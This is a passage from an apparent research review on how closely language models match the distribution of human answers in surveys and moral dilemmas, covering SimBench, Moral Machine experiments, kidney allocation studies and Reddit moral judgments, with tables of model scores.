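Chen and colleagues found that stated percentages also exaggerate group differences. They measured how much of the variation in answers a trait such as political affiliation explains, from 0 to 1, and subtracted the human figure from the model's. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the American questions, the median excess was 0.10 with stated percentages and 0.08 with single answers. The stated percentages were much closer than the single answers to the overall spread of opinion, but they didn't reduce the stereotyping.

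### Combining the two kinds of distribution

Liu and colleagues propose a compromise, which they call the balanced distribution. It is a weighted average of the two readouts:

$$D_q(i)=w\,M^{\text{token}}_q(i)+(1-w)\,M^{\text{stated}}_q(i) .$$

The aim is to keep the shape of the stated percentages while making sure that the top answer is the one the model would give. If $t$ is the top answer by token probabilities, the method chooses $w$ to minimize the average over questions of

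$$\text{TV}(D_q,M^{\text{stated}}_q)+\lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\ \max_{i\neq t}D_q(i)-D_q(t)\right) .$$

The first term penalizes moving away from the stated percentages. The second applies only when another answer ranks above $t$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Human answers do not appear in the formula, but they affect the result because the team uses them to choose $\lambda$.

Suppose a model's token probabilities give yes 97%, but the model states that 40% of people would say yes. With a weight of 0.4 on the token probabilities, close to the average weight for GPT-4o, the balanced distribution gives yes 63%. If 65% of people actually say yes, the balanced distribution is off by 2 percentage points and the stated percentages are off by 25. If 40% do, the stated percentages are exactly right, while the balanced distribution is off by 23 points and has the wrong top answer.

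Liu and colleagues tested the method with six models on the same three sources of questions as Meister and colleagues, fitting the weight on some questions and scoring it on others. The stated percentages had the same top answer as the token probabilities on 71.6% of questions, and the balanced distribution did on 95.6%. The average total variation distance from people's answers was 0.288 for the stated percentages and 0.338 for the balanced distribution, an increase of about a sixth, though Liu and colleagues describe it as slight.

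The trade-off score subtracts the distance from the share of matching top answers, so it gives equal weight to one percentage point of each. By this measure, the balanced distribution beats both readouts for every model on average. On OpinionQA alone, plain token probabilities did better for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (0.665 against 0.643). Someone who cared only about matching people would still choose stated percentages, because the balanced distribution keeps the model's own top answers, which matched people's about as well as the stated ones did.

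## On which questions do tuned models win?

Large tuned models match the distribution of people's answers more closely than their base versions do when most people agree, but less closely when opinion is almost evenly divided. Small tuned models usually do worse than their base versions overall. The evidence comes mainly from SimBench, a benchmark on which Hu and colleagues scored 45 models. They had the tuned models state percentages but calculated the base models' distributions from token probabilities, and this difference in method probably accounts for a good part of the tuned models' lead.

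### What SimBench measures

SimBench combines 20 existing datasets, with answers from people in more than 130 countries. Some are opinion surveys, including OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Others include choices between gambles, ratings of jokes, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, and the judgments about sentence pairs that Nie and colleagues collected. SimBench converts all of these to multiple-choice form and draws two test sets from them. One has 7,167 questions, each with the answers of all participants. The other has 6,343 cases that ask about a specific group, such as people aged 30 to 49. The prompt tells the model which people it stands for, such as American workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk.

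The score starts from total variation distance. For question $i$ in dataset $D$, with $U_j$ as an even split over the options of question $j$,

$$S_i=100\left(1-\frac{\text{TV}(H_i,M_i)}{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j\in D}\text{TV}(H_j,U_j)}\right).$$

A perfect match with people's answers scores 100, and a program that always splits its answers evenly averages 0 over the whole dataset. If an even split is 0.30 away from people's answers on average in some dataset, a model that is 0.24 away on one question scores 20 there. The even split itself scores 100 on a question that divides people 50/50 and −50 on one that divides them 95/5.

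SimBench has no majority agreement score, so it can't show a ranking reversal. *RADIUS* (2026), a set of survey measures, scores the order of the options and the distribution separately. The closest evidence in SimBench is a check on eight tuned models, in which Hu and colleagues measured how well each model's ordering of the options matched people's. That measure and total variation distance rank the eight models almost identically, with only DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini swapping places, by 0.001. All eight models stated percentages, and the two kinds of score also mostly agreed under that readout in the previous section.

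### Large models gain from tuning and small ones lose

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, so it closed about 40% of the distance between an even split and the human answers. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero. The table shows the 13 base models that have a tuned version in the benchmark, from smallest to largest.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.84 | −12.04 | −20.9 |
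| Gemma 3 4B | −0.65 | −1.91 | −1.3 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 2.56 | −21.36 | −23.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.75 | 6.36 | −2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.12 | −0.15 | −4.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.66 | 18.62 | +11.0 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 13.83 | 9.59 | −4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.92 | 20.75 | +8.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.53 | 18.33 | +12.8 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 15.90 | 18.32 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.27 | 23.76 | +11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.21 | 16.56 | +15.4 |
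| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.34 | 27.61 | +14.3 |

Tuning worsened models' match with the spread of opinion in every pair of base and tuned models below 10 billion parameters, but improved it in seven of the eight larger pairs. Size matters much more for the tuned models. From 3 to 72 billion parameters, the base Qwen2.5 models gain 4.5 points and the tuned ones gain almost 40.

The Llama 3.1 8B result is too close to call. By raw total variation distance, the tuned version is slightly closer to people's answers than the base version (0.320 against 0.324), but it has the lower score. This is because dividing by each dataset's baseline gives extra weight to datasets where people's answers are close to an even split, and base models do well on those.

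OLMo-2's developers also released checkpoints from the middle of tuning. Supervised tuning lowered the score at all three sizes. Preference training with DPO then lowered it further at 7 billion parameters, from −11.36 to −19.62, but raised it at 13 billion, from −20.54 to 9.42, and at 32 billion, from 11.28 to 19.80. So DPO can improve a model's stated percentages, even though other studies found that it narrows, or fails to widen, the range of answers a model gives for itself.

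Subject matter also makes a large difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 on OpinionQA but 5.5 on choices between gambles and −19.2 on how funny people find a joke. On the jokes and on a questionnaire about Machiavellian attitudes, all five top models did worse than predicting an even split across the answers. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models reluctant to voice such attitudes. That is plausible, but their breakdown by dataset covers only these five tuned models, so we can't tell from it whether base models do better.

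### Consensus questions and split questions

To see where the gains come from, Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by how much people disagreed. Their measure is normalized entropy, which divides the entropy of the human answers by the highest value it could have with that number of options:

$$\text{normalized entropy}=\frac{\text{Ent}(H_q)}{\log K_q} .$$

It runs from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when the answers split evenly across all options. Dividing by $\log K_q$ makes questions with different numbers of options comparable.

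| Human answers | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|
| 95/5 | 0.29 |
| 76/24 | 0.80 |
| 60/40 | 0.97 |
| 85/5/5/5 | 0.42 |
| 55/25/15/5 | 0.80 |

They then grouped questions with similar entropy and averaged the change from base to tuned model over the 13 pairs. On the questions with the most agreement, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points, or about 0.13 in total variation distance. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reached zero at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. That level of disagreement is not extreme, since a yes/no question reaches it when about three-quarters of people give the same answer (see the table).

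The decline is nearly a straight line, with a correlation of −0.942, but that figure describes averages over many questions, and individual questions are far less predictable. In a regression on single questions, entropy and controls for dataset and model together explained only 17% of the variation in distance. The direction is still clear, since base models came about 0.12 closer to people and tuned models moved about 0.05 further away as normalized entropy rose from 0.4 to 0.9.

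The three-quarters threshold from the first section may explain why the crossover falls near a normalized entropy of 0.8. On a yes/no question, a program that always gives the majority answer and one that splits its answers evenly are equally far from people's answers when 75% of people agree, where the entropy is 0.81. With four options, and the remaining people spread evenly over the other three, the tie comes when 62.5% agree, at an entropy of 0.77. So we would expect a crossover at roughly 0.8 if tuned models favored the popular answer more and base models stayed closer to an even split, as the evidence on base models suggests they do, even if neither kind of model could distinguish the questions that divide people from the rest.

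Real models are much less extreme than these two programs. On a yes/no question with complete agreement, the programs would differ by 0.5 in total variation distance, almost four times the largest average gain that Hu and colleagues found. The calculation also assumes that the concentrated program always picks the right answer. Small tuned models may often pick the wrong one, which could be one reason they lose overall.

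A benchmark with more near-even questions would therefore have favored the base models, and one with more consensus questions would have widened the tuned models' lead.

### Separating the help from the harm

If tuning makes answers too concentrated, it is odd that the best scores belong to tuned models. Hu and colleagues tried to resolve this with a mediation analysis, a method that splits an effect into the part that passes through some intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Here the intermediate variable is the entropy of the model's predictions. The analysis fits two regressions, with controls for human entropy, the dataset and the model family:

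$$\text{entropy}=a\cdot\text{tuned}+\dots \qquad\qquad \text{score}=c'\cdot\text{tuned}+b\cdot\text{entropy}+\dots$$

Tuning lowered the normalized entropy of the predictions by 0.11 ($a$), and each unit of entropy added 15.6 points ($b$). The product is a loss of 1.74 points from reduced entropy. The rest of the effect ($c'$) was a gain of 6.46 points, which Hu and colleagues attribute to better instruction-following and a better understanding of the group in the prompt. The net effect was a gain of 4.72 points.

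Tuning plausibly both helps and hurts, but the figures for each effect are rough. The second regression assumes entropy has the same effect on every question, although the breakdown above suggests that spreading answers out raises scores on split questions and lowers them on consensus questions. The loss of 1.74 is therefore an average over both. The net gain also exceeds the average of the 13 changes in the table, which is about 1.5 points. The choice of models may explain some of that difference. In the regression on single questions, Hu and colleagues left out the tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B and OLMo-2 7B, which lost the most, and included large models such as GPT-4.1 that have no public base version. If the mediation analysis used the same models, its estimate of the gain from tuning includes some of the benefits of size.

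The biggest problem is that every tuned model stated percentages and no base model did. The regressions can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the change in readout, so the 6.46 points include both.

### How much of the lead comes from the readout?

Hu and colleagues tested part of this by also reading the tuned model in each of the 13 pairs from token probabilities, the method they had used for the base models. Every tuned model did worse this way, and many scored far below zero, on a chart whose scale reaches −80. No base model in these pairs scored below −0.65, so the base model would have won in those cases. The team used this result to justify giving each kind of model the readout that worked better for it. The result also means that the large tuned models' lead in the overall table depends on letting them describe the distribution.

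They did not report the opposite test, in which base models also state percentages. Grief-Albert and colleagues ran it on their three pairs, using 59 Pew questions about the economy. The table converts their average total variation distances to SimBench's scale, with the even split's distance of 0.271 as the zero point. "Own answers" means the model answered 100 times in free text as a respondent.

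| Model | Base, own answers | Tuned, own answers | Base, stated percentages | Tuned, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 8 | −37 | −3 | −5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 3 | −69 | 13 | 21 |
| Olmo 3 32B | −1 | −58 | 18 | 32 |

When both models use the same readout, the base version wins easily on own answers, and the tuned version wins on stated percentages by 8 and 14 points in the two larger pairs. A comparison like SimBench, which takes own answers from the base model and stated percentages from the tuned one, would give the tuned versions leads of 18 and 33 points. More than half of each lead would come from the difference in readout. Three pairs and one survey topic are a small sample, and free-text answers aren't the same as token probabilities. But the tuned versions' remaining advantage appears in the larger pairs and not in the 7-billion-parameter pair, which matches the effect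 of size in SimBench.

The remaining advantage looks like forecasting skill. Among eight models, SimBench scores correlated strongly with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects (0.94), and much less with scores in competition mathematics (0.48). Giving models more time to reason did not help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with a reasoning budget (39.46) than without one.

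Hu and colleagues also ran the base models in compressed form to save memory, while outside services ran the tuned ones. Compression is unlikely to matter much, since compressing a tuned Llama 3.1 8B as heavily as the 70-billion-parameter base models raised its distance only from 0.262 to 0.272.

### Training on human choices instead

Methods other than ordinary preference tuning can also improve a base model's score. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers trained on Psych-101, a large collection of human choices from laboratory experiments. Minitaur is its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

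| Llama 3.1 size | Base | Standard tuned | Trained on human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4.12 | −0.15 | 14.50 |
| 70B | 1.21 | 16.56 | 8.54 |

At the larger size, standard tuning wins by 8 points, and at the smaller size Minitaur wins by almost 15. The standard tuned models did best on consensus questions and got worse as disagreement grew, while Centaur and Minitaur were weaker on consensus questions and improved as disagreement grew, much as base models do. Hu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training help in different ways and that developers might combine them. However, they grouped Centaur and Minitaur with the base models for the readout, so the different patterns may partly reflect the difference between token probabilities and stated percentages.

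### Models released in 2026

SimBench's models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody can repeat its comparison of base and tuned models on the strongest current models, because their developers don't release the base versions. Tuned models have improved, at least on stated percentages. On the same 59 Pew questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had a distance of 0.142, about 48 on SimBench's scale, compared with 32 for the best open model. These questions differ from SimBench's, so the result doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40.80 on SimBench.

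Newer models still have trouble when they must produce the spread of answers themselves. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 social science experiments with leading general-purpose models and with Chiron, a model they trained to match human response distributions. For 25 effects from eight of these experiments, they compared the models' Cohen's $d$ with the human value. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups, so a model that gets the difference right but has a quarter of the human spread produces a $d$ four times too large. The general-purpose models' values were off by 1.25 to 3.90 on average, and Chiron's by 0.22. Wrong averages could also cause these errors, but Ye and colleagues point to earlier findings that simulated groups vary too little and so exaggerate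 effects.

*Posterior Twins* (2026) reports both a top-answer score (modal accuracy) and a distributional score (Wasserstein distance) for the same recent models, which SimBench does not. The table covers 226 test cases. Higher modal accuracy and lower Wasserstein distance are better.

| System | Modal accuracy | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.770 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.762 | 3.99 |
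| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.761 | 4.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.749 | 2.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.742 | 4.19 |
| TL-Twin Alpha | 0.705 | 1.16 |

TL-Twin Alpha, one of the systems the paper presents, has the worst modal accuracy and by far the smallest distance. Among the general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 ranks first on distance and fourth on accuracy. These are ranking reversals, but the accuracy rankings are uncertain. Claude Opus 4.7 leads TL-Twin Alpha by about 15 cases out of 226 and GPT-5.4 by only about 5, which could easily be chance. None of the general-purpose models is a base model, so these reversals are between tuned models and competing systems.

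## Do models exaggerate majority preferences in moral dilemmas?

Large tuned models often exaggerate majority preferences in moral dilemmas. In forced-choice dilemmas, they usually choose the majority option when the case is clear, but far more consistently than people do. Some models have no clear preference or the opposite one, and rewording the prompt can reverse a model's preference. Almost all of the evidence comes from tuned models. None of the studies in this section ranks the same models by both majority agreement and a distributional score, so none directly shows a ranking reversal.

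### The Moral Machine and its measure

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail. In every dilemma, both options kill someone. In one version written for language models, the car can carry on and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red light, or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside. The original experiment, published in 2018, collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

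A single answer to this dilemma can't show whether age, the red light or being a passenger made the difference. The experiment therefore varied nine such traits at random and estimated the effect of each one separately. The measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For age it is

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{age}}=P(\text{spare}\mid\text{young})-P(\text{spare}\mid\text{elderly}) ,$$

where each term is the share of decisions that spare a group with that trait, averaged over all the other traits. An AMCE of 0 means that the trait makes no difference, and 1 means that it settles every case.

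Suppose two groups differ only in age, and sparing one means sacrificing the other. An AMCE of $a$ then means that the young group survives in $(1+a)/2$ of the decisions. The table compares people, whose AMCE is 0.3, with two invented models.

| | AMCE for youth | Spares young/elderly | Same side as most people? | AMCE gap from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3 | 65/35 | – | – |
| Model A | 0.8 | 90/10 | yes | 0.5 |
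| Model B | −0.1 | 45/55 | no | 0.4 |

A majority score gives model A full credit, since it favors the young as most people do. A distance score penalizes it for being much too strong, and ranks it behind model B, which favors the wrong side slightly. (The total variation distances are half the AMCE gaps, 0.25 and 0.20, so the order is the same.)

An AMCE averages over dilemmas, so it doesn't fully determine the distribution of answers to each one. A model that spares the young group 65% of the time in every dilemma has the same AMCE as one that always spares it in 65% of the dilemmas and never in the rest. A very large AMCE does show that one trait nearly decides the answer, regardless of the dilemma's other features.

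To score a model overall, researchers take the Euclidean distance between its nine AMCEs and people's:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left(a_k^{\text{model}}-a_k^{\text{human}}\right)^2} .$$

### The same direction, but stronger

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and a small Llama 2 chat model on up to 50,000 of these dilemmas. Most of the models favored humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. GPT-4 favored humans, larger groups and pedestrians who obey the law more strongly than people do. PaLM 2's preferences differed most from people's, and it slightly favored saving the smaller group. Its stated reason was often that this would result in fewer deaths, which was false.

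These models are now outdated, but Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) found the same pattern in more detail in a larger study of 52 models, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. The table shows approximate AMCEs for people and for two of OpenAI's model families. Where the human value is a range, the study rounds it inconsistently.

| Preference | People | GPT-4 | Most GPT-4o models |
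|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6–0.7 | above 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Lawful over unlawful | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Young over elderly | 0.5 | – | 0.2 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

GPT-4 favors the same side as people on five of the six traits listed for it, and on most of those its preference is stronger than theirs by about 0.3 or more. The GPT-4o models have stronger preferences than people on law, pedestrians and species but a weaker one on age, so exaggeration depends on the trait as well as the model.

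GPT-4 still came closest to people of any model family, with distances of 0.6 to 0.8. Most of the remaining distance came from its preferences being stronger than people's. The six gaps in the table alone give a distance of about 0.78. Shrinking all six of GPT-4's preferences by 40% would cut that to about 0.37 without reversing any of them. Temperature scaling similarly brought GPT-4's survey answers closer to people's without changing its top answers.

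A model with weak preferences can also have a smaller distance from people than one that more clearly shares their preferences. Later versions of GPT-3.5 were almost neutral on age and law and only mildly favored humans over pets (0.2). Their distances were 0.7 to 0.9, while most of the GPT-4o family had distances of 0.9 to 1.0, even though that family preferred the same side as people on six of the seven traits listed. Ahmad and Takemoto did not count how many of people's preference directions each model matched, so this only hints at a reversal. They also report no matched base and tuned versions, so the study can't show the effect of tuning.

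### A coin flip does fairly well

A program that flips a coin in every dilemma has an AMCE of 0 for every trait, so its distance from people is the combined size of people's own preferences, about 1.1 or 1.2 using the rounded values. This program is the counterpart of the uniform baseline, and many models are no closer to people than it is. The open-weight models in the 52-model study had a median distance of 1.2. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus were also at 1.2, because they reversed some human preferences and exaggerated others.

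Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, put 6,500 Moral Machine dilemmas to chat models in ten languages and measured the root mean squared error, which is the Euclidean distance divided by 3. Three small models chose more or less at random, yet their errors (0.32 to 0.34) were lower than those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B (0.36 to 0.40). Only Gemini 1.0 Pro did better than the small models, at 0.299. Vida and colleagues warn that the small models' low errors don't indicate similar morals.

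Llama 3 70B was by far the worst, at 0.672. Its preferences were about as strong as people's (an average absolute AMCE of 0.26, against 0.27) but mostly pointed the other way, toward saving pets, passengers and smaller groups. Ahmad and Takemoto had found the same model among the closest to people. The prompts differed, though. Takemoto's asked which case was "better for autonomous driving", while Vida and colleagues told the model that it was a self-driving car and must choose a scenario. Vida and colleagues suspect that the wording explains why their GPT-3.5 results also conflicted with Takemoto's, but they didn't test this. Llama may also have sometimes named the group to save rather than the outcome it preferred, which would make human-like preferences appear reversed.

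Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the order of the options skewed earlier results, and that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as slight as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that the earlier findings about models' moral judgments are unreliable. That seems right for any precise ranking, or for the AMCE of a particular model. It is less clear that their results undermine the evidence that models generally overshoot, since option-order effects unrelated to the traits would tend to pull an AMCE toward 0 if the order is random.

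Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Larger models were closer to people, but a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by only about 21%. The fitted line falls from roughly 1.4 at 1 billion parameters to 0.7 at 1 trillion, passing the coin-flip level around 5 to 10 billion. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the small ones. Size explained only half of the variation, and the shrinking distance could mean either that larger models have milder preferences or that they get more of the directions right. Takemoto mostly left out base models because they often give unreliable answers to conversational prompts.

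The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes this work as showing that larger models align closely with people's aggregate preferences but express them in an exaggerated, almost deterministic way. This fairly describes GPT-4 on species and group size, but it fits few of the smaller models.

### Who gets the kidney?

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, studied a different dilemma, in which two patients need the one available kidney. They reused cases from earlier experiments with people. In the first set of 14 cases, the patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependents. Each model answered every case 60 times, for 840 answers per model.

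When patients differed in one trait, the models mostly made the same choice as the majority of people, favoring younger patients and lighter drinkers. The exception was the number of dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents.

The models were also much more uniform than people. The table shows how often answers went against the most common choice.

| Respondent | Answers against the most common choice |
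|---|---|
| People | 17.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2% |

Llama departed from its usual choice in 2 of its 840 answers. The most common choice in the table appears to be each model's own, because Claude's low figure would otherwise be hard to reconcile with its reversed preference on dependents. The table therefore measures how concentrated each model's answers are, and a model can appear very consistent while disagreeing with most people.

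Concentrating on one answer did not hurt the models' scores much on these cases. On average, about 83% of people made the most common choice, so a program that always made that choice would have an average total variation distance of 0.17 from them, compared with 0.33 for an even split. Concentration hurts more when people are divided and the model picks the less popular side.

This happened regularly on a set of cases built to be controversial. When one patient was better on every trait, more than 90% of people typically agreed, and the models chose the same patient. When the traits conflicted, most models often preferred the patient most people did not choose. These models put more weight on expected years of life gained and hours worked after the transplant, while people cared more about time spent waiting and obesity.

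A further experiment suggests why. Dickerson and colleagues compared eight patient profiles in all 28 pairs, with 289 people and 30 runs of each model. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. So a model can agree with people about each trait on its own and still disagree when the traits conflict, because it decides by a single trait.

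The models also rarely chose the undecided option, flipping a coin, which people used fairly evenly across the cases. Rewording the option, for instance as "I need more information", made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models still rarely chose it.

### What training on human decisions repaired

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open-weight models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, and tested them on ten more decisions by each person. The table shows how often the models predicted the person's choice, with and without a coin-flip option.

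| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |

Guessing between two options would score 50%, so the models started out barely better than chance. After training, Qwen3 did about as well as a decision tree fitted to the same data (77.6%), which suggests it had learned most of what simple rules about the patients' traits can predict.

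Training also made the models express indecision, but it did less to improve their predictions of when people would be undecided. More than 60% of the models' coin flips came on decisions where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the decisions where the person had flipped a coin. Dickerson and colleagues suggest training directly on the distribution of human choices, as Spectrum Tuning does for surveys.

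### Newer models are more decisive

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) tested models on hard dilemmas, where each action breaks or risks breaking some moral rule. Most models were still quite uncertain, with answers close to evenly divided. A smaller group, including GPT-4 and early Claude models, had clear preferences, with average splits of about 80/20.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 302 of these dilemmas to 22 tuned models. In one, killing a gang leader is the only way to save hostages. To reduce the effects of wording, they used three question forms and both orders of the options, and sampled 60 answers per dilemma. In 19 of the 22 models, the median probability of breaking the rule was below 50%. For most developers, newer models kept to the rules more firmly than older ones, often with a median below 25%. The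 most decisive models of 2023 were already about that lopsided, so what has changed is mainly how many models are this firm.

The models' preferences were firm, but changing the details of a dilemma still shifted them. Mentioning the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering or making the victim a relative usually made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it, whatever their initial probability.

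It didn't guarantee agreement with people either. The team surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas and sorted each result into "break the rule", "keep the rule" or "ambiguous" (a 40–60% split). GPT-4o mini matched people's category on 65% of the dilemmas, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, on 50%. Twenty dilemmas are too few to rank the models. Still, a score with an "ambiguous" category is a useful compromise between majority agreement and distributional scores, because it penalizes a model for being certain when people are divided.

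### Does tuning cause the exaggeration?

The best evidence on this concerns a different exaggeration, of omission bias. This is people's tendency to prefer harm that results from doing nothing over harm they cause by acting. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), four tuned models showed a stronger omission bias than a representative sample of 285 Americans. In two follow-up experiments, one using everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, most of the models were also biased toward answering "no", so their advice could flip when the question was reversed.

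According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between the two ways of asking averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models. When the altruistic choice meant changing nothing, the models chose it 99.25% of the time on average, and people about half the time.

In the last experiment, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The chat-tuned version had both biases. The base version and Centaur, a version trained on human choices in psychology experiments, had neither. This suggests that chat tuning caused the biases, and the experiment is the closest thing to a base-and-tuned comparison in the dilemma literature. However, the base model may have shown no bias because it answered every question roughly evenly, as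 many base models do. Centaur's result is harder to explain this way, but the accounts of this experiment don't include a distance from people's answers for any of the three versions.

Some of the bias toward "no" may come from the answer format. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) used 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models to separate the effects of the answer word, its position in the list of options and the moral stance it expresses. The largest apparent yes–no biases came almost entirely from word and position. Several of the newest models instead appeared unbiased when the question was flipped but still favored one type of verdict. When models answered in free text and another model recorded the decision, the results largely agreed with a separate graded measure of the answering model's stance (median correlation 0.87). Forced choices can therefore make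 a model's moral views look more lopsided than they are.

Here too, the ranking of models depends on the score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (2024) compared GPT-4o with three other models on ethical dilemmas before fine-tuning. GPT-4o gave the most polarized answers and had the best cross-entropy (0.669, against about 0.725), which penalizes giving a low probability to the answers people chose. On a second measure, meant to capture calibration to the spread of human answers, GPT-4o was worst and Llama best. GPT-4o's cross-entropy was only slightly better than the 0.693 that a 50/50 answer to every yes/no question would score, assuming the study used natural logarithms, as is usual.

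### One model against many people

One objection to most of these comparisons is that human answers vary mainly because people differ from one another, and a single model has no such differences. One person asked the same dilemma 60 times would probably give nearly the same answer each time, and we wouldn't call that exaggeration. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that a model is neither an individual participant nor a population, and that treating its repeated answers as if they came from independent participants makes the results look more certain than they are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) raises the same statistical problem and adds that, because models' answers vary so little, they lead researchers to greatly underestimate how many participants a human study would need.

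Dickerson and colleagues reply that they are comparing the advice people receive with what people would decide themselves, not treating the model as a population. When one system advises everyone who consults it, its distribution of answers is the distribution of advice they receive. They also found that showing models a few of a person's decisions did not restore the missing variety, because the models still failed to reproduce that person's preferences.

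The reply works for advice and for allocation decisions, where a 60/40 split among people could become the same verdict for everyone. It doesn't justify significance tests that count each repeated answer as a new participant. It also doesn't show that the models can't estimate how people disagree, because in these experiments they only chose an option. SimBench has tuned models estimate what share of people would choose each one.

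## What happens on everyday moral judgments and norms?

Early benchmarks of everyday morality mostly scored models against a single label for each situation. The Commonsense Norm Bank, used to train the 2021 model Delphi, and ETHICS, a 2020 test set, rely mainly on labels such as right and wrong. Scruples (2021) allowed a finer comparison, with 625,000 human judgments on 32,000 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports that Scruples showed sharp divisions on a substantial share of everyday norms. Many later studies of the same forum still reduced each dilemma to the majority verdict or the most upvoted one.

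### Ten models on Reddit dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) keeps the full split of human judgments on each dilemma. The team collected 22,451 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and commenters rule on whether they were in the wrong. Because models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text, the team had GPT-4o mini retell each post in neutral language. They then asked it three times whether the retelling came from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never identified. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, or 32 per dilemma. Each judgment has a verdict, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and a written reason.

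Ten models then judged every dilemma as many times as people had. The score is the absolute gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behavior acceptable:

$$\Delta_i=\left|P_i^{\text{human}}(\text{acceptable})-P_i^{\text{model}}(\text{acceptable})\right| .$$

With two options, this equals total variation distance. The table gives the average gap at temperature 0, where a model nearly always repeats its most likely answer, and at temperature 1, where its answers vary according to its own probabilities.

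| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of all the models | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.38 | 0.34 |

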